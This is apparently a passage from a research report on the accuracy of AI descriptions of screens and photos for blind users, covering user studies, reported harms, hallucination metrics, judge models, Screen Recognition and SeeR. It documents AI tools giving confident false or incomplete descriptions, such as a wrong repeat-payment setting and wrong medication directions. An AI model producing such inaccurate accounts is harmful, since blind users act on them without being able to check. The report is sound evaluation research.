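In a reply to *An Answer-Shaped Object* (Charli-Jo, 2026), an essay on the AppleVis forum, a guitarist who posts as Hmc described trying to reset a piece of guitar equipment through the menus on its small screen. Hmc confirmed with text recognition apps that the phone had a clear view. Given the same view, ChatGPT or a similar assistant repeatedly said it couldn't see the screen properly. It also told Hmc to go down "about two or three times" in a menu, and gave instructions for another company's product.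 Hmc finished the reset with Seeing AI's live text reading.

Text recognition could catch a wrong price in the same way, but not a wrong icon or switch setting. Another of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked Be My AI about the buttons on a grill and could tell that it had listed them in the wrong order. The interviewee couldn't use Seeing AI to check the answer because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

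### Relying on what the user already knows

Prior knowledge is the easiest check, and it lets users catch some errors immediately. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed was in a bar they knew well when Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because the salad couldn't be that old. Experienced users of text recognition automatically correct "dot corn" to "dot com".

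A plausible error is much harder to catch. When one interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study used Seeing AI to read some paperwork, it gave the deadline as October 1st. The printed date was "10/01", for 10 January, but nothing in the spoken version sounded wrong. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that a few participants accepted incorrect readings, typically of things with complicated layouts, such as the control panel of a microwave or the knobs on a washing machine. Those readings were of photographs, but a control panel has a good deal in common with an app's settings screen.

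Prior knowledge can also lead users to doubt a correct description. A school employee doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people about using AI to access the visual world and in place of asking other people. Those who already knew something about the subject found the AI's answers easiest to check. But the authors point out that people often turn to AI because they have no other access to the information, which is when they are least able to judge the answer. The bank's customer typed in the payee and the amount and would notice if the description got either wrong, but might not notice an error in the fee or arrival date, which come from the bank, or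 in the "monthly" switch, which the customer may never have known about.

### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can check icons, colours, switches and anything else the accessibility tree leaves out, and may mention things the user didn't know to ask about. People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues planned this help for important matters. Otherwise they asked when it was convenient, for example by checking the colour of a shirt with the driver picking them up.

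Help from people has drawbacks too. The people Tang and colleagues spoke to were often reluctant to call a volunteer because the quality varied and starting again with a stranger took effort. One woman said people sometimes assumed she couldn't do things because of her age. Sighted people also make mistakes. One man described how an agent from Aira, a paid service whose trained staff describe things over a video call, agreed with an AI description of someone's hands resting on a braille book, when the "book" looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. On the bank's screen, a helper asked only to read out the amount might never mention the switch.

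Privacy matters especially on screens, which often show messages, medical results or bank balances. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey that asked users of AI descriptions how they would want to read sensitive information. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% would choose it over a human reader. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would. Many of the features described earlier send images to an outside company, so a user may not want to show a private screen to either the tool or a person who could check its description.

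### Certainty about wrong answers

People check an answer when something makes them doubt it. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how often that happens. Twelve blind and low-vision people used a phone app at home that named grocery items. The app was an older kind of image recogniser, not a vision-language model, and the researchers had trained it on 15 products, some of which felt alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. After hearing the list of products, participants picked up each item, photographed it, listened to the app's label, and said whether the label was right and how certain they were. If the app had low confidence, it said "Don't know" and they took another photo. Each person went through all 15 items twice.

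The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better on the second round than on the first. Even so, eight of the twelve did not think spotting errors was difficult. Participants were certain or very certain in 90% of cases when they accepted a correct label and in 84% when they accepted a wrong one. Liu and colleagues cite this result in their TouchingSpace paper when they write that people were almost as certain of wrong outputs as of right ones. The 84% is rough because participants accepted only about 44 wrong labels. Participants were less certain when they correctly rejected a label (76%) than when they wrongly accepted one.

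These participants could feel the weight of a can or shake it, and they knew that the answer had to be one of 15 products. Someone listening to a screen description has neither advantage, but can often check it with a screen reader. The app's answers were also only a word or two long, whereas a description of a whole screen may contain a dozen claims. A listener who recognises most of them as true may be inclined to believe the rest.

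Before the test, Hong and Kacorri asked participants about the camera apps they already used. In 9 of 20 participant-app pairs, the participant never checked the app's answers. Some trusted the app, and others thought its mistakes were obvious. One participant saw the problem with judging an app this way, saying, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

People who notice a problem may blame themselves. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one interviewee told Sakib and colleagues, explaining that the AI couldn't identify something if the lighting or distance was wrong. The researchers call this self-blame bias and argue that it protects the model from criticism. Users are sometimes right to blame themselves, because many photos are poor. Six interviews are also too few to show how common the bias is. Users don't have to aim a camera to take a screenshot, so they can't blame a bad photo, but they may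 still wonder whether they had the wrong window open or asked the question badly.

### The harm people report

The best figures on harm come from the American Foundation for the Blind's survey. Of the 290 blind and low-vision respondents who used AI descriptions, 61 (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them. Among sighted users, some of whom had other disabilities, 29 of 332 (9%) said the same.

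Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users are worse off because they can't confirm a description by looking and may use the tools for more serious matters, such as financial and medical information. More frequent use probably also explains part of the gap. Of the blind and low-vision users, 51% used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. That is more than five times the share, but blind and low-vision users were only about two and a half times as likely to report harm. The survey therefore can't show whether any single description is more dangerous to a blind person than to a sighted one.

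The survey also cannot show how often screen descriptions cause harm, because its questions covered pictures, videos and text of all kinds, and the results do not separate screens from camera photos. The 21% may also be too low, because people can report only harm they have traced to an error. For example, someone who paid for travel insurance by mistake might never connect the charge with a description that left out a ticked box.

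One person quoted in the report used an AI tool to read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The person wrote that the tool gave "some very incorrect information" that would have led to serious filing mistakes if they had not checked with a human. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." That person no longer uses AI for such tasks without asking a human to confirm.

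Both people caught the error before it caused harm. Only another person could help with the tax forms, because the screen reader couldn't read them. The medication error was obvious because creams aren't chewed. If the AI had instead said to apply the cream four times a day rather than twice, the user would probably have believed it.

Several of the interview stories are also near misses. The school employee nearly gave their family the wrong emergency number. Another man almost microwaved a packet of macaroni and cheese because Seeing AI had called it a hot pie. Interviews are bound to produce more stories like these than stories of undiscovered errors, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

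People use AI for serious matters as well as trivial ones. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users in March 2025. 39 (45%) said they would always or mostly rely on AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against this. In the interviews, however, people said they would turn to a human, or at least double-check, when medicine was involved. The samples are different, and what people say they do about risk in general may not match what they do with a particular bottle when nobody else is around.

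### Why error rates for photos don't carry over to screens

Garg and colleagues also measured how well four models identify products when describing photos taken by blind people. They used pictures from VizWiz, a collection of images that blind people had submitted with questions, and recorded whether each one was blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed. The best model, GPT-4.1, recognised 98% of the products in clear photos, 75% in photos with any quality problem and 69% in photos with several.

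A screenshot is never out of focus or tilted, so the 75% would be too low an estimate for screens if nothing else could go wrong. But the 98% isn't a reliable estimate for screens either. Naming a box of cereal requires getting one fact right, usually from large print, while describing the bank's transfer screen requires getting ten right, some of them from a greyed-out button or the position of a switch. Screenshots also have their own problems, including the shrinking, bad timing and mismatched accessibility trees discussed in the previous section.

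Some of the results may apply better to screens. The models did worse on the curved labels of cans, which have no equivalent on a screen, but also on nutrition panels, which resemble the dense tables on many screens. In the survey, the error people met most often in product descriptions was missing information, such as a brand name or an ingredient. Blur and bad framing can explain some of these omissions in photos, but a model can leave things out even when it has a perfect image of a screen.

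The camera figures do apply when someone photographs a screen with a phone, as Hmc did with the guitar equipment. People have to do this with ovens, card readers and other devices that have no screen reader. They then face the problems of both the camera and the interface.

### Compared with no access

Blind users often reply that an imperfect description may still be better than none. Charli-Jo, who is blind and has worked in assistive technology for four decades, makes this case in the AppleVis essay. A blind person who asks a model about the view from the Eiffel Tower can't check the answer against the view, but would otherwise have no description. Even a rough answer has value because it lets the person join a conversation about the view.

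Charli-Jo doesn't apply this to everything. The essay compares a model's answer to dead reckoning, in which a navigator estimates a ship's position from its speed, direction and time at sea. A rough estimate is very useful in the open ocean, but the same margin of error can be fatal in a rocky harbour. Charli-Jo adds that the people who gain most from these answers may be the least able to tell when an answer is wrong.

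A forum member called Khomus objected that checking an answer usually takes another person: "I may as well just have another person around then." Charli-Jo agreed that having to check answers could make a tool less useful than asking someone, but said an untrustworthy tool can still have some use.

Much of this disagreement comes down to stakes, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose a correct description is worth *b* to the user, and acting on a wrong one costs *h*. The description is wrong with probability *p*, and the user catches a share *c* of the errors at no cost. On average, the description is better than nothing if

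(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

If 5% of descriptions are wrong and users catch half of the errors, roughly the share caught in Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, the descriptions are worth having as long as an uncaught error does less than 38 times as much harm as a correct description does good. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values for screens.

An unlabelled button in a music app passes easily. Without a description the user hears only "button", and if the model wrongly calls it "shuffle", the worst result is probably the wrong song. With the tax form, a correct answer might save an hour, but a mistake could lead to a penalty and months of letters. The user could also have asked a person to read the form, so *b* is only the time, money or privacy saved by not asking. Khomus's objection is strongest here, because if the user has to bring in a person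 to check the answer anyway, most of that benefit is lost.

For someone with nobody to ask and a deadline that evening, *b* may be much larger. Even then, a wrong description can be worse than none. A user who hears only "button" knows that something is missing and may be careful, but an incorrect label such as "Continue without insurance" gives the user no such warning.

The people Dey and colleagues interviewed already sort tasks in much this way, using AI to draft emails and prepare presentations but preferring a person for financial, medical and navigation matters. Dey and colleagues point out that this leaves users to spot failures and assumes they can tell in advance when the stakes are high. The bank's customer has heard the $250 payment described as a one-off, and might think that checking it isn't worth a phone call. But the "monthly" switch is on, so the payments would come to $3,000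 over a year.

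## How the accuracy of screen descriptions is measured

The description of the bank's transfer screen had five correct facts and three false claims, and it left out three things. Its score depends heavily on which test is used, and the best-known tests for image captions would miss most of its errors.

### Early tests for photographs

Researchers first measured hallucination in captions for photographs. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the photo, using 80 everyday categories such as dogs, benches and forks. Its main score is

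CHAIR = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

The score is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image, so lower is better. If a caption mentions a person, a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and the image has no bench, the score is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

A tester could adapt CHAIR to screens by counting interface items instead of objects. The bank description mentions seven: the payee, amount, account number, fee, arrival date, Confirm button and Edit button. Only the Edit button is invented, so the score is 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. The false claim that the payment is a one-off doesn't count, because it misstates a switch's setting rather than inventing an item. "Press Confirm" passes because there is a Confirm button, even though it is disabled. A wrong amount would also pass, since the screen does show an amount. CHAIR has no penalty for leaving out the error message.

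POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the photo and half are about absent objects. The hardest absent objects are those that often appear alongside what the photo does show, such as a fork next to a knife and plate. An Edit button that is missing from a payment page poses the same kind of difficulty. Guijia Zhang and colleagues' test of elements missing from a screenshot, described earlier, worked similarly.

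Testers can also ask yes/no questions about states and values, such as whether the "monthly" switch is on. But such a question directs the model to the switch, while a request to describe the screen does not. A model might correctly answer that there is no Edit button and still mention one when describing the page freely. Questions also can't reveal what a description would leave out, because the tester has already chosen what to bring up.

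### Faithfulness and coverage

Scoring the description itself takes two measures, one for what it states and one for what the user needed:

faithfulness = statements the interface supports ÷ all statements in the description

coverage = needed facts the description states correctly ÷ all needed facts

The bank description makes eight statements. The five about the payee, amount, account number, fee and arrival date are right. The other three are wrong: that the payment is a one-off, that Confirm works and that there is an Edit button. Faithfulness is therefore 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625.

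If the customer needs all ten facts on the screen, coverage is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Of the other five facts, the description contradicts two (the "monthly" switch and the disabled button) and omits three (the error message, the empty field and the Cancel button). Reporting contradictions and omissions separately helps because a false statement discourages the customer from checking.

Either measure is easy to game when used alone. For a screen with ten facts, "You are sending $250" has a faithfulness of 1 but a coverage of 0.1. A description that gave all ten facts and invented ten more would have a coverage of 1 but a faithfulness of 0.5.

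Both scores also depend on how the tester splits sentences into statements. "Press Confirm to send it" could count as two statements, one that there is a Confirm button (true) and one that it works (false). Faithfulness would then rise to 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67, even though the description hasn't changed. Research teams that split sentences differently can't compare their scores.

Coverage is even more sensitive, because someone has to decide which facts the user needs. If the customer had asked only "How much am I sending?", the amount would be the only needed fact, and coverage would be 1. If the question had been "Why can't I send this?", the needed facts would be the disabled button, the error message and the empty field, and coverage would be 0. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises many common measures for question-answering systems because they reflect what sighted people prefer, not what blind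 people need to know. A sighted tester might well list a page's logo and colours but forget to include whether a button works.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Suppose two descriptions of a payment page each make ten statements, nine of them correct. One calls a green banner blue, and the other gives the amount as $205 instead of $250. Both have a faithfulness of 0.9.

A tester can distinguish a description with the wrong colour from one with the wrong amount by giving each statement a weight. If the amount has a weight of 10 and each of the other nine statements has a weight of 1, the total is 19. The description with the wrong colour then scores 18 ÷ 19, or 0.95, and the one with the wrong amount scores 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47.

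A weighted average can still hide a serious error. On the bank's screen, a tester might give the payee, the amount and the "monthly" switch a weight of 10 each and the other seven facts a weight of 1. Coverage then rises from 0.5 to 23 ÷ 37, or 0.62, because the description got two of the three important facts right. But the customer could still make a $250 payment every month, so a tester should also report how many descriptions contain at least one serious error.

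The weight given to each error should also depend on how likely the user is to notice it. The customer typed in the amount and will probably catch a mistake in it, so the "monthly" error may deserve more weight.

A user in the Be My AI diary study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had a similar advantage when the app read the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The user asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether the app had processed the photo again or simply agreed with the user. If the app had said $89.99, the error would have been much smaller, but the user would probably have believed it.

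### Using a model as the marker

Marking by hand is slow. A thousand descriptions with eight statements each require 8,000 checks for faithfulness alone. Researchers therefore often have another model do the marking, but that model may be unreliable.

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined in detail how accurately agents that operate phone apps describe the screen. The agents wrote out their reasoning about the screen before choosing an action, and a judge model could compare this text with the screenshot, although the text was not meant as a description for blind people. The researchers gathered failures from existing collections of phone tasks and sorted them into eight types, the first four concerning perception and the last four reasoning.

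| Type | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The condition of the whole screen, such as acting before a page has loaded |
| Element existence | Whether something is there, such as a "back arrow" in an empty corner |
| Element attribute | An element's appearance, purpose or operation, such as tapping a slider instead of dragging it |
| Element relation | How elements fit together, such as the row and column of a time slot |
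| Instruction | The step it was told to take, such as opening settings instead of clicking a slide |
| Context | Consistency, such as planning to press one button and pressing another |
| Logic | The reasoning from one step to the next |
| Fact | Outside knowledge, which it makes up |

The categories suit agents better than descriptions. None of them covers omissions. The researchers class an overlooked element as an attribute error, reasoning that the agent came across the element and failed to recognise it. A ninth label, "no fatal hallucination", includes false statements too minor to affect the agent's decision. An agent that calls a blue button green and then presses it correctly would receive this label, though a blind listener would have heard the wrong colour.

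The judge receives the task, the screenshot, the agent's reasoning and action, and a reference answer. Its instructions are to check every element in the reasoning against the screenshot, including whether the element exists and whether the agent has understood its appearance and function. It then checks where the agent clicked and whether the reasoning makes sense. The reference answer is only a guide, because there is often more than one right move. For example, an agent can go back by tapping an arrow on the screen or by using the phone's back command.

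The judge then names the first type of error it finds, or reports that there is none. It gives one verdict for the whole answer, so its results can't be turned into a faithfulness score, which requires a verdict on each statement.

To test the judges, the researchers labelled a set of answers themselves, with up to three error types for each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, matching their labels 89.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 81.4% of the time on the type. Six other models, including GPT-4o, matched the labels on the first question between 73.7% and 78.7% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that about two-thirds of the answers contained a hallucination, so a judge that always answered "hallucinated" would have been right about 67% of the time, only about 7 to 12 percentage points below those six models.

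The scores may also be too high because of how the researchers revised their labels. When several judges disagreed with a label, the researchers reviewed the case, and if they all found the judges' answer reasonable, they could add it or replace one of their own labels with it. They defend this as a way of correcting mistakes, and it probably often was, but it also brought the labels closer to the judges' answers. For most models, agreement varied with which researcher had done the labelling. ByteDance's Seed-1.8 matched one researcher's labels 84.0% of the time and another's 62.4%. Gemini 3 Flash matched each of these two researchers' labels about 90% of the time.

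Jin and colleagues then had three of the judges mark three small open agents on tasks chosen because agents often fail them. Gemini 3 Flash found hallucinations in 57.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, 54.5% of GUI-Owl-7B's and 41.3% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. Training on about 9,000 examples, which taught the agents to describe the screen before deciding what to do and to check their answer afterwards, cut these rates to 25.0%, 21.3% and 21.7%. All three judges found large improvements, but their results for the agents before training differed. The other two judges put GUI-Owl-7B's rate before training at 39.0% and 41.8%.

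The remaining errors may be fewer than these rates suggest. On the hand-labelled answers, Gemini 3 Flash caught 94.3% of the hallucinations, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 19.5% of the clean answers. If those rates held for the trained agents, then

reported rate = 0.943 × true rate + 0.195 × (1 − true rate)

and a reported rate of 25% would correspond to a true rate of only about 7%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had deliberately included some correct answers that differed from the reference, to make the judges' test harder. But the problem grows as models improve. A model that hallucinated in 1% of its answers would still have a reported rate of about 20%, almost all of it the judge's mistakes.

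*ScreenAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an older study, shows how much a model can miss when it has to find the problems on a screen itself. It describes a tool that checks Android apps for faults that would affect screen reader users. A modified version of TalkBack moves through the screen and records the text it would normally speak. GPT-4o then reads this transcript and reports problems, such as a button whose spoken label is a programmer's internal name.

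Six accessibility experts, one of them a blind screen reader user, examined 14 app screens without seeing ScreenAudit's reports and identified 163 errors. ScreenAudit found 69.2% of them, missing about 50, while a widely used automated checker found 31.3%. ScreenAudit's precision was 71.3%, so more than a quarter of the problems it reported did not count as real errors.

ScreenAudit checked apps rather than descriptions, but marking a description for omissions is similar because the marker also has to notice what a listener would not get. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which was one of the weaker judges in *HalluClear*, about 15 percentage points behind Gemini 3 Flash. ScreenAudit also found at least four errors that the experts had overlooked but later confirmed on review. People who list the needed facts for a coverage score are likely to overlook some too, and a description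 would then get no credit for including them.

### Locating an element is a different skill

Many published scores for how well models handle screens come from benchmarks that test whether a model can locate an element. In ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, both of which Jin and colleagues used, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns a point on the screen. The answer is right if the point falls on the correct element. Researchers usually call this score "grounding accuracy", which is easy to mistake for a measure of whether the screenshot supports a description's statements.

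A high location score is weak evidence that a model describes screens accurately. The instruction already identifies the element, so the model doesn't have to choose what to mention, name it, or report any text, price or setting. On the bank's screen, a model could find the "monthly" switch and the Confirm button every time, and the test still wouldn't show whether it could detect that the switch was on and the button was disabled.

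A low location score doesn't prove that a model describes screens badly, either. In the GUI-Primitives tests described earlier, GPT-5 did far better when it could pick a numbered element instead of giving coordinates.

Training can reduce a model's hallucinations while making it worse at locating elements on a screen, so comparing models only by location score can make the training look like a failure. In one version of their experiment, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples without the structured reasoning or the later reinforcement learning. Its hallucination rate fell from 57.5% to 39.2%, but its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. The same training reduced UI-TARS's hallucination rate from 41.3% to 35.8% and made it worse at locating elements on both benchmarks.

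### Accurate descriptions that fail the user

A description can have no false statements and still be of little use. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, tested this with descriptions of 3D models, the digital shapes that people edit and print. Kim, who is blind and designs such models, first had 12 sighted people describe models to him while he copied them in clay. The team turned the best ways of describing a shape into scripts and checked the scripts for errors. Sighted researchers then acted as an AI assistant and read from the scripts to ten blind and low-vision participants. This ruled out hallucination as a cause of any problems.

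The participants listened, asked questions and made their own clay copies. They then asked for one change to the model, as if they were instructing an AI. All found the opening overview overwhelming and interrupted it or asked to hear some of it again, yet nearly all also wanted more detail. After hearing a careful account of a skull's eye sockets, one participant said, "That whole description was completely useless to me," but was also frustrated that the script didn't give the number of flat faces that made up the top of the skull.

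Most participants discovered gaps only when they tried to choose a change. One wanted to add claws to a dragon, then realised they didn't know whether it already had some. Another wondered whether the model of the US Supreme Court had writing on it. Kim and colleagues call this the "use-to-editing gap". A description can be enough to give a general idea of an object but not enough for changing it, because any change may affect a feature the user didn't know to ask about. Similarly, "A transfer to J. Morris" is enough for the bank's customer to recognise the page, but they need to know about the "monthly" switch to press Confirm safely.

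The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Two rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 for both of their models, but a sighted researcher gave all four of their clay copies a 1, the lowest score in the study, for both overall structure and individual parts. These figures are only suggestive, because one person did all the scoring, some people are better with clay than others, and the team collected the confidence ratings mainly to start a discussion. Only two of the ten participants had any experience of 3D modelling.

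An omission can also give the user a false belief. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), an AI described only some of the panels in a scientific figure, and a blind scientist concluded that the figure had fewer parts than it did. A faithfulness score would not detect this error, because every statement in such a description can be true.

Kim and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. Two of these, accuracy and completeness failures, correspond roughly to low faithfulness and low coverage. In a third, expression failure, the information is correct but in a form that the listener can't use. Be My AI did this when it gave positions relative to the photo, such as "top left of the image", to people who wanted to know where something was relative to their hand. Similarly, for someone who moves through a page on a computer one element at a time, "the second button after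 the heading" would be more useful than "the button in the top right corner".

In a navigation failure, the user could have got the information but didn't, as when the bank's customer doesn't think to ask whether the payment repeats. A tester therefore has to decide whether to measure coverage after the first answer or after the whole conversation. A tester who already knows about the repeat-payment switch will ask about it and overestimate what a real customer would learn.

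Most of the everyday examples in the Be My AI study involve camera photos. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026), which covered the study in the technology press in October, summarized it as finding that the app often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information users need. This was partly because the app didn't let users send a question with their first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before asking for what they wanted. Six of the eleven participants considered this a serious limitation. A person Sakib and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint about AI descriptions: "I don't need to know there's a table there."

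One participant in the Be My AI study was looking for a TV remote and wanted the app to tell her when it wasn't in the picture, so that she could move on to the next photo. An accurate description of everything else in the room would have scored 1 for faithfulness but 0 for coverage, because the only fact she needed was that the remote wasn't there. When another participant tried to read a large restaurant menu, the app repeatedly left out whole sections. She suggested that it first list the sections and then ask which one she wanted, much as screen reader users go through a page's headings before reading it.

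One participant also used the app on screenshots to find out whether a robot vacuum had finished cleaning. He guided the app through the colours, room labels and battery level until it could work out the answer. A description that listed all of these correctly might still not have told him the answer. In such cases, the list of needed facts has to include the conclusion as well as the text and symbols on the screen.

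User feedback is not a reliable substitute for testing a description. In the lab, eight participants gave the app feedback such as "helpful" or "great", though some of them hadn't found the description sufficient. One answered "helpful" even though they couldn't find the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology.

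Kim and colleagues propose testing the listener's understanding directly, then checking whether the listener can specify a change. For screens, a researcher could play someone a description of a practice banking page, ask what will happen if they press Confirm, and then have them make the payment. This would take longer than scoring the description's text but also catch expression and navigation failures. The results for 3D models may overstate the problem for screens, because shapes are hard to put into words, while much of a screen is already text.

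None of these tests scores screen descriptions for blind users on both faithfulness and coverage. Microsoft's testing of Narrator, described earlier, comes closest because it covered both accuracy and completeness, but Microsoft gives no scores. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 of their exchanges as a dataset called Ask&Prompt, with notes on what each user was trying to do, which a tester needs to know to decide which facts count towards coverage. A version for screens would also need a list of those facts for each question, and an accessibility tree captured at the same moment as the screenshot so that markers could check, for example, whether a switch was on.

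## Tying descriptions to the interface's own data

A tester can compare a model's description of a switch with the accessibility tree. Developers can also use the tree while the software is preparing the description, so that the model has fewer facts to guess. In the strictest designs, ordinary software collects the facts and the model only puts them into words.

### Copying facts instead of generating them

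If the bank's developer has labelled the transfer screen properly, the accessibility tree has an entry with the role "switch", the name "monthly" and the state "on". Software can turn this into "monthly, on" without a model, and that process cannot produce "a one-off payment".

Many tools instead copy the tree into the model's prompt. *Insight* (2026), a design for an Android assistant, collects each element's text, type and position through the phone's accessibility service. It converts them to JSON, a text format that preserves how the elements are nested, and sends the result to a language model. The prompt contains the right facts, but the model still writes its answer freely, so it can mix them up, as GPT-4o did when it confused the last-name and phone-number fields of a new contact. A stricter design would have the model write a sentence with a gap, such as "Monthly payments are [state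 of switch]", and have ordinary code fill the gap.

Code can also report changes by storing a page's text, comparing it with the text a moment later and reading out the difference. If "Cart (1)" becomes "Cart (2)", the shopper can hear both values instead of relying on a model to infer from two screenshots whether the item was added.

A description should also keep the interface's own labels. Renaming "Remove from album" as "delete" changes the meaning. Even if a synonym is accurate, a user who searches the page for it won't find the control.

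Positions on the screen can show which elements belong together. If a product name, a price and a button lie inside the same rectangle, a fixed rule can group them the same way on every visit. A model working from a screenshot might match the price to a neighboring product instead.

Finally, each statement can link to the element it describes. A user who hears that the payment repeats could then jump to the "monthly" switch and have the screen reader announce it. JAWS's Page Explorer similarly lets users open a page's links from the summary. Linking statements this way makes false ones quicker to check, but it can't reveal omissions, because a fact left out of the description has no statement to link from.

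### Screen Recognition: elements from pixels

These techniques work only when the tree has content. Apple's Screen Recognition, a mode of VoiceOver, instead builds its own list of elements from the picture alone. In *Screen Recognition*, Xiaoyi Zhang, de Greef and colleagues (2021) describe training a small model to find buttons, text, sliders and other elements in a screenshot. The training data was 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps, on which forty workers had marked the elements. Text recognition reads the words, an icon recogniser names 38 common icons, and fixed rules put everything in a sensible order. Users then swipe through the results as if the developer had supplied them.

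This ties each announcement to a place on the screen, but the announcement is accurate only if the model interprets the pixels correctly. The model's mean average precision was 71.3%. This score accounts for both missed elements and false detections, so it isn't the share of elements the model identified correctly. Switches scored above 90% whether they were on or off. Unticked checkboxes scored 77.5%, but ticked ones scored only 27.4%, partly because the model often mistook them for icons. Someone relying on the system could easily have missed a ticked box that adds travel insurance. The system also did not detect whether a control was disabled, which the team left for future work.

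The designers set a strict threshold for marking an icon as clickable because they preferred missed buttons to false ones. A user who is told that a decorative icon is a button presses it and nothing happens, but a user may still try a real button that the system didn't label. When the system marked an icon as clickable, it was right 90% of the time, but it marked only 73.6% of the clickable icons.

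Nine VoiceOver users compared using apps with and without Screen Recognition, mostly apps they had found difficult. Their average usability rating rose from 2.08 to 3.73 out of 5 with it. They knew that the researchers had built the system, and four of them were Apple engineers, so the ratings may be generous. Still, one participant set a high score in a game whose accessibility tree had been empty. Another could finally read the text in a book app but couldn't turn the page, because that required a swipe from the edge of the screen, which nothing visible indicated.

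Some labels accurately described an icon but didn't make its function clear. For example, the system labeled the icon for moving an item down a list "down arrow". Participants learned what such icons did by experimenting. A language model could have labeled this one "move item down" from the start, but it could also have wrongly labeled it "download".

### SeeR: fixed rules for structure, a model for wording

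In *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the tree with a language model. Their Android screen reader, SeeR (Spatial Screen Reader), groups elements into units such as a product card or a menu. The user hears a short summary of each unit and double-taps to reach the elements inside.

The researchers first measured what TalkBack users currently hear. They chose 50 pages from ten popular Chinese apps for shopping, travel, social media, finance and entertainment, and swiped through each page from start to finish. Of TalkBack's 1,858 stops, 535 (28.8%) conveyed nothing useful. Some were unnamed icons, some repeated the previous announcement, and some were internal codes such as "01CN01pv1no7qe2iL1chua". On 17 of the pages, TalkBack left a group of related elements before finishing it and came back later. Reaching one chosen target on each page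 took an average of 18.7 swipes.

SeeR builds its groups without a model:

1. It takes a snapshot of the page's elements and drops those with no area on the screen, along with those that have neither text nor an action.
2. It groups elements that lie inside the same larger element or share a parent in the snapshot.
3. It groups leftover neighbours that line up in a row or column, provided they are similar in size and close together.
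4. It simplifies the result, for example by removing unlabelled containers that cover at least 80% of the screen and by breaking up groups with fewer than three members.

On a typical page this takes about six milliseconds. SeeR then sends the whole structure to a small language model from DeepSeek. The model names the page, summarises each unit and rewrites poor labels, but it can't move an element from one unit to another.

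The prompts instruct the model to "use a conservative description rather than guessing" when evidence is thin, keep existing labels that are already clear, and avoid naming functions that the content does not support. But they also instruct it to infer what an unlabelled icon does from the surrounding content, the icon's position and any other data. The model receives only text, so it cannot see the icon itself. In one of the paper's examples, SeeR turns "button" into "Open shopping cart" because the neighbouring elements suggest it.

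#### How well the grouping worked

Two of the researchers marked the correct groups by hand, and the team compared these with SeeR's groups pair by pair. A card with three elements, such as a name, a price and a button, contains three pairs. Precision, the share of SeeR's pairs that the researchers also grouped, was 0.996. Recall, the share of the researchers' pairs that SeeR found, was 0.711.

SeeR therefore hardly ever grouped unrelated elements, but it left many related ones separate. The second error is safer, because announcing a price separately only adds an extra swipe, while putting it in the wrong card could lead the user to buy the wrong item. These figures cover only the grouping, not the wording the model added afterwards.

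#### Informative is not the same as true

With SeeR, the share of uninformative stops fell from 28.8% to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues credit the model's wording, but SeeR also removed empty elements and merged others before the model received anything, so the wording can't account for all of the improvement.

More importantly, the raters judged whether each announcement was meaningful, not whether it was true. If the icon that SeeR calls "Open shopping cart" actually opens a list of saved items, the label is wrong but would probably still count as informative. A plain "button" is accurate but counts as uninformative, so a model could improve its score by guessing more often. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have had to press each relabelled control and compare the result with the label.

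#### Actions that went missing

The team also listed every action a sighted person could take on the 50 pages and counted how many each screen reader failed to offer. SeeR missed 14.8%, slightly more than TalkBack's 12.2%.

| Type of app | Missed by TalkBack | Missed by SeeR |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 25 (8.0%) | 33 (10.6%) |
| Travel | 51 (16.1%) | 100 (31.5%) |
| Social media | 18 (7.1%) | 9 (3.5%) |
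| Finance | 30 (13.6%) | 39 (17.6%) |
| Entertainment | 37 (16.8%) | 15 (6.8%) |
| All | 161 (12.2%) | 196 (14.8%) |
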